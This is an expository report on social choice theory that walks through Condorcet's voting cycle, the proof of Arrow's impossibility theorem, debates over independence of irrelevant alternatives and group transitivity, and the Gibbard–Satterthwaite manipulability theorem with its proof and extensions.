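# Arrow's Theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem and What Each Way Around Them Gives Up

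## What problem do the two theorems address?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a decision or a ranking of the options. Two results have shaped the subject. Around 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that nearly every voting rule sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences. The same mathematics applies whether the options are election candidates, tax policies or whole distributions of income and work.

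### Condorcet's three voters

Three people and three options are enough to produce the trouble that Arrow generalized. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the Enlightenment, published the example in 1785. Let the voters rank options A, B and C as follows:

- Voter 1 puts A first, B second and C last.
- Voter 2 puts B first, C second and A last.
- Voter 3 puts C first, A second and B last.

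Suppose the group settles each pair of options by majority vote. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A two to one, even though A beat B and B beat C. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle.

Each voter in the example has a clear favourite and would choose it if deciding alone. The group has no such option, because whichever one it picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. Committees often don't notice this because they vote in rounds, and the order of the rounds then decides the winner. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If the first vote is between B and C, A wins, and if it is between C and A, B wins. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, saw the same pattern in the US Congress of the time,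 where the three options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Cycles are not inevitable. If voter 3 swaps the bottom two places and ranks the options C, B, A, then B beats A (with voters 2 and 3) and C (with voters 1 and 2). An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*. (Some definitions, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, also allow ties.) If three voters rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and only 12 produce a cycle. A group that could choose its voting rule after seeing everyone's preferences might therefore be able to use majority voting most of the time, but a group usually has to choose the rule beforehand.

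### Rankings, profiles and rules

A *ranking* orders the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they tie. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x ranks no lower than y, and y ranks no lower than z, then x ranks no lower than z. The majority verdicts in Condorcet's example are complete but not transitive, so they do not form a ranking.

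A *profile* is a list of every person's ranking of the same options; the three lines above are one profile. A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns each profile into one group ranking. A *social choice function* picks one option for each profile. A social welfare function yields a social choice function if we take the top option in the group ranking and add a way to break ties. Getting a group ranking from a social choice function is harder. Voting in rounds always gives Condorcet's three voters a winner, even though their majority preferences don't form a ranking.

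In this literature, a *dictator* is a person whose strict preferences the group follows in every profile, whatever the others prefer. Someone whose ranking matches the group's on one occasion is therefore not a dictator, and neither is a chairman whose casting vote decides a tie. When the dictator is indifferent between two options, the others' preferences may still affect the group's choice.

The last distinction concerns utility, a number that stands for how good an option is for someone. *Ordinal utility* shows only the order of the options, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C mean the same as scores of 100, 2 and 1. *Cardinal utility* also shows the relative size of the differences, so the second set of scores means that the step from B to A matters 98 times as much to this person as the step from C to B.

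Even cardinal utility scores cannot simply be added across people, because the scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying all of voter 2's scores by a thousand changes neither voter 2's choices nor the relative sizes of voter 2's gains and losses, but the sum over the three voters will then nearly always match voter 2's preference. Ruling this out requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a statement that compares one person's utility level, gain or loss with another's.

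### Why economists gave up comparing people

It seems natural for an election to collect only rankings, but in economics this restriction was a break with the past. Sen recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that the older welfare economics of Francis Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou descended from the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and judged policies by the total utility they produced. This required comparing utility between people, and in the 1930s economists came to doubt that they were entitled to make such comparisons.

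The main target was a familiar argument for redistribution. The more of anything a person has, the less that person values one more unit of it. So a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does, and a transfer from rich to poor raises total utility, provided it does not reduce production much. Robbins (1932), a British economist writing on the scope of economic science, accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion, because the premise is about one person's valuations and does not justify comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

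Robbins supported this by contrasting two disagreements. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But if they disagree about how the satisfaction A gets from an income of £1,000 compares with what B gets from twice as much, asking does not help, since A and B may each claim to get more satisfaction at the margin. Testing their blood would not measure satisfaction either. If someone from a caste society insisted that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as lower castes did, one could call the view hateful, but Robbins saw no way to prove it false.

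Robbins granted that people compare satisfactions all the time. He thought it convenient for public finance to treat everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, and he thought societies that assumed otherwise were unstable. He objected only to presenting the assumption as a scientific finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod that has since been reprinted (Robbins 1997), he described the practical implications of their differences as "very slender". Arrow went much further in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". People can still openly make comparisons that they consider value judgments, but not ones that they consider meaningless.

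The doubt was older than either of them. Sen credits Robbins with the line that every mind is inscrutable to every other, but William Stanley Jevons wrote it in 1871. In the passage, which Levy and Peart (2016) reproduce, Jevons supposes that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. Nobody could ever discover the difference if it were in the same proportion for everything. As with voter 2's scores, multiplying every value by the same number does not change behaviour.

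From about 1940, economists replaced the sum of utilities with the *Pareto comparison*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change counts as an improvement if it makes everyone better off or, in a slightly stronger version, if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The resulting programme, called the "new welfare economics", needed no comparisons between people, but it still involved ethics. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, argues that its basic assumptions clashed with the separation Robbins had proposed.

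The Pareto comparison is safe, but it is nearly useless for policy, because most policies hurt somebody. Arrow gives the example of a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, a government could leave everyone better off by abolishing the tax and rearranging incomes and other taxes. But many rearrangements would do this, some better for one group and some for another, and the Pareto comparison does not rank them. There is also no good reason to consider only changes that harm nobody, unless one regards the existing distribution as sacred.

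Nicholas Kaldor proposed that state x is better than state y if the winners in x could compensate the losers so that everybody ended up better off than in y, even if no one actually pays the compensation. An obvious objection is that unpaid compensation doesn't help the losers. Tibor Scitovsky also showed that the test can contradict itself, because x can pass it against y while y passes it against x. This is the same kind of inconsistency found in majority voting, even though the test involves no votes. It can occur because each direction of the test compares possible redistributions in one state with the actual distribution in the other.

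Abram Bergson made a different proposal in 1938, which Paul Samuelson developed in 1947. They supposed that society has a function that assigns a level of welfare to every complete state of affairs, and that policy should aim for the highest level that resources permit. If the function rises whenever anyone's utility rises, no Pareto improvement on its best attainable state is possible. The function also chooses among all the states that allow no Pareto improvement, which the Pareto comparison could not do. Bergson and Samuelson left open which function to use, since that depends on value judgments. The question became how to derive such a function if the only information available was each person's own ranking of social states.

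Once economists had put the question this way, they were working on Condorcet's problem. Sen points out that, for purposes of analysis, utility rankings with no comparisons between people contain much the same information as ranked ballots.

### What Arrow did differently

Arrow came to the problem in the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, where mathematicians were applying game theory to US–Soviet relations. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), he recalled that the philosopher Olaf Helmer was bothered that the theory gave each player a utility function, when countries are not individuals. Arrow answered that Bergson had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked him for a written explanation.

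Arrow had learned the logic of relations from the logician Alfred Tarski, and began the explanation by replacing every utility function with a ranking. Majority voting was the natural way to combine the rankings, but Arrow knew it would fail because he had already come across the cycle in abandoned work on firms with several owners. He tried other rules, then stopped looking for a better one and began to write down the conditions any acceptable rule would have to meet. Within a few weeks he had proved that no rule could meet them all.

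Nearly all earlier writers started from particular voting rules. Condorcet defended pairwise majority voting. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a points system, in which each option earns points for its position in each ranking and the highest total wins. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, studied some of the same questions in the nineteenth century, and Duncan Black returned to them in the 1940s. Such work can show that a given rule has a defect, but not that a rule nobody has yet thought of would share it.

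There are too many possible rules for combining voters' rankings to check them one by one. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. A social welfare function assigns one of the 13 rankings to each profile, so there are 13 to the power 2,197 such functions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Arrow instead fixed a few conditions and asked which functions meet all of them. Roughly, the conditions are that the rule should yield a ranking for every profile, respect unanimity, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and have no dictator. Answering the question this way also covers rules that nobody has invented yet.

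Mathematicians often call such conditions axioms, which can make them sound like truths of geometry. Arrow described his own as value judgments that "could be called into question". The proof shows that they conflict, but not which of them a group should give up. Most of the later literature is a debate over that choice.

Bergson and Samuelson wanted a social ordering for the preferences that people actually have, while Arrow wanted a rule that covers every profile of preferences they might have. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering but have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. Little had a point, though perhaps a narrower one than it first appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Sen and others have replied that a rule can cover many profiles without any link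 between its results in one profile and its results in another. On that view, the real dispute is over the condition that creates such a link by requiring the rule to compare two options only by how people rank those two.

### Coherent rankings and honest reports

Arrow asked whether a group can reach social decisions from "known individual tastes" by combining its members' rankings into a coherent group ranking. Gibbard and Satterthwaite dropped the assumption that the rankings are known. A voting rule can use only what people report, and people who understand the rule may get a better outcome by misreporting their rankings. Their theorem is also about social choice functions, which only have to pick a winner rather than rank every option.

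Condorcet's voters show that the two problems are distinct. Suppose the group votes in rounds, first A against B and then the winner against C. If everybody votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, voter 1's last choice. But if voter 1 votes for B in the first round, as if B were their first choice, B beats A with the votes of 1 and 2, then beats C with the same two votes. Voter 1 gets their second choice instead of their third. The procedure always produces a winner, even though the group has no coherent ranking, but it still rewards a false report.

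This report first explains why Arrow's conditions conflict, then turns to the manipulation of voting rules, because the two proofs have much in common. It then examines what changes when preferences share a structure, when utilities are comparable, or when a group may use other information, lotteries, payments or different axioms. Those answers determine whether the theorems also apply to conflicting aims within one agent, or to AI systems that learn from many people's judgments.

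## Why can no ranking rule meet all of Arrow's conditions?

Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite list of people. A rule takes their profile, in which ties may occur, and returns a verdict on every pair of options. In the form that has since become standard, his five conditions on the rule are these:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile.
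- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, complete and transitive, perhaps with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x strictly above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group follows on every pair and in every profile.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): if each person ranks x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the group also ranks x and y the same way in both.

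The theorem is that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Arrow's first published version contained a small error. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) credits Blau with finding it in 1957. The version above goes back to the 1963 second edition of Arrow's book.

A rule can easily meet four of the five conditions and fail one. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, and Borda's points system fails only IIA. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. A rule that always lists the options alphabetically, regardless of voters' preferences, fails only weak Pareto. With just two options, majority voting meets all five conditions, because a cycle requires at least three options.

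Unrestricted domain concerns the variety of preferences, not of options. Arrow imposed it because a group picks its rule before it knows what its members want. When the group already knows something about their preferences, the condition can be too strong. For example, if the options are ways to divide a pie and everyone cares only about their own slice, the rule doesn't have to handle someone who prefers a smaller one.

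Non-dictatorship rules out very little. If voter 1 gets their way except when all the others unanimously disagree, the rule has no dictator in Arrow's sense. If the domain is restricted, though, someone who only follows others can count as a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a member of a three-person committee who adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Under majority voting, Zelig always has a second vote on his side, so he counts as a dictator. An unrestricted domain prevents this because it includes profiles in which Zelig disagrees with both other members and loses.

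### Winning on one pair means winning on all

The proof tracks which coalitions can decide how the group ranks two options. A coalition is *decisive* for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition strictly prefers x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. Starr and Moon (2010) prove the theorem for rankings without ties in their lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem*, which follow Sen's treatment. Allowing ties changes only one step of the proof.

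Suppose that a coalition G gets x ranked above y when all its members prefer x and everybody outside G prefers y. Starr and Moon call such a coalition *almost decisive*. As far as we have shown so far, G might still lose if some outsiders also preferred x, because a sufficiently strange rule could respond to extra support for x by moving it down.

Let z be any third option, and consider a profile of this kind:

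- Everyone in G ranks x first, then y, then z.
- Everyone else puts y above both x and z, and ranks x against z however they like.

Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule has a result here. The rule ranks x above y because G gets its way on that pair when everyone outside G opposes it. It ranks y above z by weak Pareto, because everyone prefers y to z. By social ordering, it must then rank x above z. The people outside G could rank x and z in any way, and by IIA only people's views about x and z can affect the result for that pair. So the rule ranks x above z in every profile in which all of G's members do, which makes G fully decisive for x over z.

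We can replace the other option in the pair in the same way. Suppose G ranks z above x and x above y, while everyone else ranks both z and y above x. The rule must rank z above x by weak Pareto and x above y because of G's power, so it ranks z above y. Again, we have assumed nothing about how the others rank z against y.

A few replacements lead from any pair to any other. Reversing x over y takes three steps, first to x over z, then to y over z, then to y over x. Going from x over y to x over z and back gives full decisiveness over the original pair. Suppose the options are complete plans for a town, and three residents can get one particular plan ranked above one other against the wishes of everybody else. Those three can then settle every comparison on which they agree.

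### Shrinking a coalition to one person

Now take a decisive coalition G with at least two members and split it into two parts, G1 and G2, each with at least one member. Let people's rankings be:

- G1: x, y, z
- G2: y, z, x
- Everyone else: z, x, y

This is Condorcet's example with blocs in place of single voters. Everyone in G prefers y to z, so the group ranks y above z. Because the group's ranking is complete, it must also rank x relative to z.

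Suppose the rule ranks x above z. Everyone in G1 prefers x to z, and everyone else prefers z to x. By IIA, the rule must also rank x above z in any other profile with this division of opinion on x and z, so G1 is almost decisive for x over z. The argument about replacing options then shows that G1 is decisive for every pair.

Suppose instead that the group ranks z above x or ties them. Since y is above z, transitivity puts y above x. Only G2 prefers y to x, so by the same reasoning G2 is decisive for every pair. (This is the step where ties matter, because it needs transitivity to hold when z and x are tied.)

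Either way, part of G is decisive, just as G was. Weak Pareto makes the whole society decisive, so we can start there and keep splitting the decisive group until one person is left. In a country of a million people, twenty halvings are enough. That last person is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator, so a rule that meets the other four conditions must violate non-dictatorship. The argument requires a finite number of people, because in an infinite society the splitting may never end.

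Any rule that meets the other four conditions has a dictator from the start. The proof does not identify which voter that is, which varies from rule to rule.

Majority voting among three people avoids a dictator by producing a cycle. Any two voters are decisive, so let voter 1 be G1 and voter 2 be G2. The majority ranks y above z and z above x. Transitivity would then require y above x, and voter 2 would prevail over both of the others. But voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so the majority ranks x above y, which completes the cycle.

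Each step of the proof also depends on a specially built profile. Le Breton and Weymark point out that such profiles may not exist when the options and preferences have an economic structure. Preferences along a single line can also make majority voting transitive.

### What independence does and does not require

IIA is the condition people most often misread. Compare Condorcet's profile (A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B) with one in which the same three voters rank B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. Every voter has moved B, but voter 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. IIA therefore requires the group to rank A and C the same way in both profiles.

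Majority voting satisfies this condition, with C beating A two to one in both profiles. The Borda count violates it. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, A and C tie at three points each in Condorcet's profile, but C beats A by three points to two in the other.

IIA compares two profiles over the same options. It does not directly concern what happens when an option disappears, though Arrow's illustration suggested otherwise. He imagined a candidate who dies after the poll, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead one. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused IIA with a different condition. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman disagreed in 1991, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Hansson at least that the example does not seem to illustrate IIA.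 A death changes which candidates are available but presumably not the voters' preferences, so there is only one profile.

A small election makes the difference clearer. Three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, which gives B seven Borda points, A six and C two. If C then dies and officials cross C off the finished ranking, B still wins. If they instead delete C from the ballots and count again, A wins by three points to two. IIA does not determine which procedure they should use, because it applies only when there is a second set of ballots to compare. Suppose that, with all three candidates still running, B's two supporters had ranked C last. A would then have beaten B by eight points to seven, which violates IIA because every voter would still have ranked A and B in the same order as before.

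Arrow gave another defence of IIA in 1963. He argued that a group can observe its members' preferences among the options available to it, but not among infeasible ones. This seems a decent reason to ignore infeasible options, but IIA also makes a group comparing two available options ignore what people think of a third available option.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the word "irrelevant" in "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) covers both candidates who are not running and candidates who are. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader were all on the ballot. It seems right that a comparison of Gore with Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also excludes voters' preferences about Nader, who was running. Those preferences were as easy to observe as any others, so observability cannot justify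 leaving them out.

However, Mackie's objection leaves open how to use the extra information. A voter who ranks Gore, Nader, Bush may prefer Gore to Bush more strongly than one who ranks Gore, Bush, Nader, or may just think better of Nader, and the ballot is the same in either case.

IIA allows a group to consider things other than preferences. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and a group must decide whether to transfer some money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Now suppose Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and the proposal is again to take from Peter and give to Paul. Their preferences follow the same pattern, but the two proposals involve different pairs of options, so IIA by itself allows the group to approve the first and reject the second.

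The other conditions remove this freedom. If Peter and Paul are the only members of the group and all four situations are among its options, approving the first transfer makes Paul almost decisive on one pair. This makes him decisive on every pair, including the one where he is rich and Peter is poor.

The published arguments for IIA are rather thin, considering how much depends on it. Perhaps the best one concerns strategic voting, which played no part in Arrow's own case for IIA. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that voting methods without IIA are open to "gross manipulability", a claim that depends on how the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem relates to Arrow's.

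### Does a group have to be coherent?

A group that wants to keep IIA might give up social ordering instead. Arrow built this condition into his definition of a social welfare function because he thought the result should "reflect rational choice-making". In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticized him for applying a property of individual choice to groups. A committee's votes can favor A over B, B over C and C over A even when every member is thinking clearly, whereas we may suspect that a single person with those preferences is confused.

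One answer is that Arrow did not need to assume that groups have minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* describe "preference" in social choice theory as partly a term of art, which does not presuppose that groups have beliefs or desires. That seems right, but it does not answer Buchanan's question. If a group's "preference" is only the output of a rule, the rationality of individuals is no reason to require that output to be transitive.

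In 1963 Arrow defended transitivity without likening groups to persons. He argued that it makes the group's choice independent of the path that leads to it. He did not develop the idea, but the economist Charles Plott (1973) did, by considering groups that divide their options into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose again among the options chosen. A procedure is *path independent* if the final choice is the same however the group first divides the options.

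Condorcet's cycle fails this test, just as it made the winner depend on the order of the rounds. A wins if the group first chooses from {A, B} and from {B, C}, but B wins if it first chooses from {A, C} and from {B, C}. A chair who knows the members' preferences can use this to steer the result. That is a good reason to object to cycles even if one agrees with Buchanan that groups are not persons.

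Plott's analysis also showed that path independence requires less than a full social ordering. It is enough for strict preference to be transitive, even if ties are not. Suppose a group of two ranks one option above another only when both members strictly prefer it, and otherwise declares a tie. One member ranks A, C, B and the other ranks B, A, C. Both prefer A to C, so the group ranks A above C. They disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so B ties with each of them. The group's verdicts do not form a ranking, because A and C both tie with B but not with each other, yet its strict preferences are still transitive.

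Sen had shown in 1969 that this weaker kind of coherence can be combined with all of Arrow's other conditions, though he noted that people would not generally find his example attractive. The two-person rule suggests why, because if it is extended to a million people, one objector can turn the preference of all the others into a tie. With Condorcet's three voters, it ranks all three options equal.

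In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), Gibbard proves that every rule of this kind is a *liberum veto oligarchy*, which he names after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. Under such a rule, there is a fixed set of people, the oligarchs, and the group ranks x above y if they all strictly prefer x, but not if any one of them strictly prefers y. Gibbard was replying to the philosopher Frederic Schick, who had proposed to resolve Arrow's dilemma by dropping transitive indifference. Gibbard did this work long before it was published. In *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard’s Harvard Seminar Paper*, Weymark (2014) traces a companion article to the graduate seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls ran in 1968–69.

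The argument about replacing options in a pair still works here. Piggins (2017) notes in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that it uses only transitive strict preference, whereas shrinking a coalition requires full transitivity. Without full transitivity, if the group ranks y above z and ties z with x, we can't conclude that it ranks y above x.

Shrinking can be replaced by a weaker result, that the people who belong to two decisive coalitions are decisive by themselves. Suppose coalitions G and H are both decisive. Let the people in both rank x, y, z from best to worst, those only in G rank z, x, y, those only in H rank y, z, x, and everyone else z, y, x. G puts x above y and H puts y above z, so the group ranks x above z. Only the people in both coalitions prefer x to z, so they must be decisive. (There must be some such people, or the group would have ranked x above z against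 everyone's wishes.) Repeating this leads to a smallest decisive coalition, the oligarchs, who belong to every other decisive coalition.

Each oligarch also has a veto. Suppose the group ranked y above x in some profile although one oligarch, Olga, preferred x. Now suppose everyone except Olga ranks a third option, z, above both x and y, while Olga ranks z between them. The group still puts y above x, and by weak Pareto it puts z above y, so it puts z above x with only Olga opposed. That would make everyone except Olga a decisive coalition, which is impossible because Olga belongs to every decisive coalition.

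Arrow's theorem now follows. Suppose there are two or more oligarchs, and one ranks the options A, C, B while the rest rank them B, A, C. The group again ranks A above C but ties B with both, which violates full transitivity. So a fully transitive rule can have only one oligarch, who is then a dictator.

Relaxing transitivity in this way therefore helps little. A small oligarchy leaves most people without power, and a large one declares ties between many options that its members could usefully have compared. Gibbard calls the resulting dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's". A group can still follow Buchanan and give up path independence too, as committees do when they vote in rounds, but then it has to decide who sets the order of the votes.

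## Why can almost every voting rule be manipulated?

Even after a committee chooses a voting rule, the result depends on what its members report. Suppose three members use Borda's points system to choose among four options, giving four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, D, while voters 2 and 3 rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone reports honestly, B wins with 11 points to A's 10.

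Voter 1 can do better by reporting A, C, D, B, which moves their second choice, B, to last place. A still has 10 points, but B drops to 9, so Voter 1's first choice, A, wins. Shah's *Manipulation in Voting* uses the same kind of example and includes Borda's reply to his critics that he meant the scheme only for honest men.

A social choice function is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A rule fails this test if there is even one profile in which a voter can gain by lying. Under a strategyproof rule, voters do not need to guess how others will vote, because an honest report is always at least as good for them as any other.

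Strategic voting can produce a result that most voters prefer, but it can also do harm. Endriss (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, imagines a Florida electorate in which 49% put Bush first, 40% put Gore first, and 11% rank Nader, Gore, Bush. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Bush wins. If Nader's supporters vote for Gore instead, Gore wins, and a majority prefers him to Bush. But Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, point out that voters abandon a third candidate because they expect that candidate to lose, and they may be wrong. A candidate whom most people like can lose because nobody knows how popular they are, and the vote totals will then hide that popularity. Strategic voting also favours well-informed voters and requires effort from everyone.

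### What the theorem rules out

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, always choose exactly one winner, and do not use chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, it has a dictator, which here means a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The theorem depends on all of these conditions. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option win. The same is true if a committee lists ten options but ignores eight of them and holds a majority vote between the other two. If voters' preferences are single-peaked along a line, choosing the median voter's favourite is also strategyproof. Payments can sometimes make honesty each voter's best strategy, and Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that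 Mix Voting with Chance*, found that lotteries provide a more limited exception.

### The proof for two voters

Shah gives a short proof for two voters, whom we can call Ann and Ben. They rank three or more options without ties. Assume that the rule is strategyproof and that each option wins in at least one profile.

Suppose x wins, and Ann then changes her ranking without moving any option from below x to above it. Then x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If Ann's old ranking puts y above x, then when that is her true ranking, she can get y instead of x by reporting the new one. If the old ranking puts x above y, so does the new one, and when the new one is her true ranking, she can get x instead of y by reporting the old one. In both cases Ann gains by lying, which contradicts our assumption. The same argument works for Ben, and for changes to both rankings if we make them one at a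 time. This property is called *strong monotonicity*.

Next, an option that both voters rank first must win. We know that x wins in some profile. If we raise x to the top of both rankings and then rearrange everything below it, x still wins, because neither change moves anything above x.

It follows that y cannot win if both voters prefer x to y. If y did win, we could raise x to the top of both rankings and keep the other candidates in the same order. Since x was already above y, no candidate would move from below y to above it, so y should still win. But x would now be first in both rankings and would have to win, which is a contradiction.

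Suppose Ann ranks x first and y second, while Ben ranks y first and x second. Both prefer x to every option other than y, so the winner is x or y. Say it is x. Now suppose Ben moves x to the bottom of his ranking. Both voters still prefer y to every option other than x, so the winner is again x or y. It can't be y, because then Ben could have gained in the original profile by pretending to like x least. So x wins even though Ben ranks it last.

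Strong monotonicity implies that x also wins in every other profile in which Ann ranks x first, because nothing can move above x in her ranking and nothing was below x in Ben's original ranking. Ann can therefore make x win by ranking it first, whatever Ben does, and we say that she *controls* x. If y had won in the original profile, the same argument would have shown that Ben controls y. So for any two options x and y, either Ann controls x or Ben controls y.

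Suppose Ann controls x, and take any other option z. There is at least one more option, w. By what we have just shown, either Ann controls z or Ben controls w. But Ben can't control w, because if Ann ranked x first and Ben ranked w first, both options would have to win. So Ann controls z. Since z could be any other option, Ann controls them all and is a dictator. By the same reasoning, if Ben controls an option, he is a dictator.

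The final step fails with two options, because there is no w.

Demuynck (2025), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, extends the result to larger groups by adding voters one at a time. He treats two voters as a bloc that always reports the same ranking. The resulting rule has one voter fewer and is still strategyproof, because if the bloc could gain by switching rankings, one of its members would gain by switching alone. So this smaller rule has a dictator. If the dictator is outside the bloc, that voter is also a dictator under the original rule. If the bloc is the dictator, the two-voter proof applies to its members when everyone else's rankings are held fixed. One of them must be a dictator, and it must be the same one whatever the outsiders report. Otherwise an outsider could switch the result from one member's favourite to the other's, and would sometimes gain by lying.

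### Where Arrow's conditions come back

Strong monotonicity has the same role here as IIA has in Arrow's proof, because it also makes some changes in voters' rankings irrelevant to the result. If x wins, it still wins no matter how voters reorder the options above it or the options below it, as long as no option moves past x.

Voter 1's example shows that the Borda count violates both strong monotonicity and IIA. A wins when voter 1 falsely reports A, C, D, B, but B wins when voter 1 honestly reports A, B, C, D. Strong monotonicity requires A to keep winning after this change, because A is first on both ballots. IIA requires the Borda ranking of A and B to stay the same, because no voter has changed their order of those two.

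Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem directly. Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard* that Gibbard used a strategyproof voting rule to construct a group ranking. He compared x with y by moving both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order between them, and seeing which one won. Strong monotonicity ensures that only people's order of x and y matters, so the comparison satisfies IIA. It satisfies weak Pareto because an option that everyone ranks first must win.

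The comparisons also can't form a cycle. Suppose we move three options to the top of every ranking and x wins. If we then drop either of the other two to third place, x still wins, so x beats the one that remains, and therefore beats both. The comparisons thus give a ranking rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so it has a dictator, who is also a dictator under the voting rule.

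The economist William Vickrey saw part of this connection in 1960. He observed that voters cannot gain by lying if the group ranking satisfies IIA and never moves an option down because it gained support. He conjectured that the converse also held, and Vlek credits Gibbard with confirming it.

This weakens McLean's defence of IIA. IIA would protect a group from strategic voting if the group could also have a coherent ranking and no dictator, but Arrow's theorem shows that it can't. A group that keeps IIA and gives up coherence is still open to strategic voting. Voting in rounds uses only majority comparisons of pairs, yet one of Condorcet's three voters gained by voting falsely under it. McLean may still be right that methods without IIA are *more* open to manipulation, but the theorem does not establish that.

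### Would a different ballot help?

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, so it does not apply when voters give each option a score from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. The totals always produce a coherent ranking, and the comparison of two options depends only on the scores those two receive.

Suppose a voter's honest scores are 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. If the other voters' totals are 20 for A, 23 for B and 5 for C, an honest ballot elects B by 31 to 30, but the voter can elect A by lowering B's score to 6 or less. If the others' totals are instead 5, 20 and 29, an honest ballot elects C. The voter can then make B the outright winner only by giving it a 10, so no single ballot is best in both situations.

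In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a theorem that covers this case and many others. He defined a *game form* as any procedure in which each person chooses one of the actions available to them, and these choices together determine the outcome without chance. The actions might be rankings, scores, ticks beside several names, or complete plans for voting across several rounds.

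A game form by itself does not determine which action is honest, because the actions need not express preferences. Gibbard asked instead whether each person always has a *dominant* action, one that serves their preferences at least as well as any other, whatever everybody else does. He proved that if a game form has three or more possible outcomes, and everyone has a dominant action for every ranking they might hold, then one person can force any of the outcomes.

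This is because any such procedure can be turned into a strategyproof voting rule. People give their rankings to a clerk, who carries out the dominant action for each of them. Nobody can gain by misleading the clerk, so the voting rule must have a dictator, and so must the original procedure. Score ballots can give a group information that rankings leave out, but they can't guarantee that it is honest.

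### Allowing several winners

Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, object that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes there are no ties, although ordinary voting rules allow them. A group could add a tie-breaking rule, but voters often can't predict how a tie will be resolved. Duggan and Schwartz therefore study rules that return a set of winners.

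Knowing how someone ranks single options does not tell us how they would rank sets of options. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem therefore covers two extreme types of voter: optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. In Endriss's simple version, suppose there are three or more options, each can be the sole winner, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying. Then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

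This conclusion is milder than dictatorship. For example, a rule that returns every candidate that anyone ranks first meets all the requirements and treats voters equally, but in a large election it would leave nearly every candidate tied.

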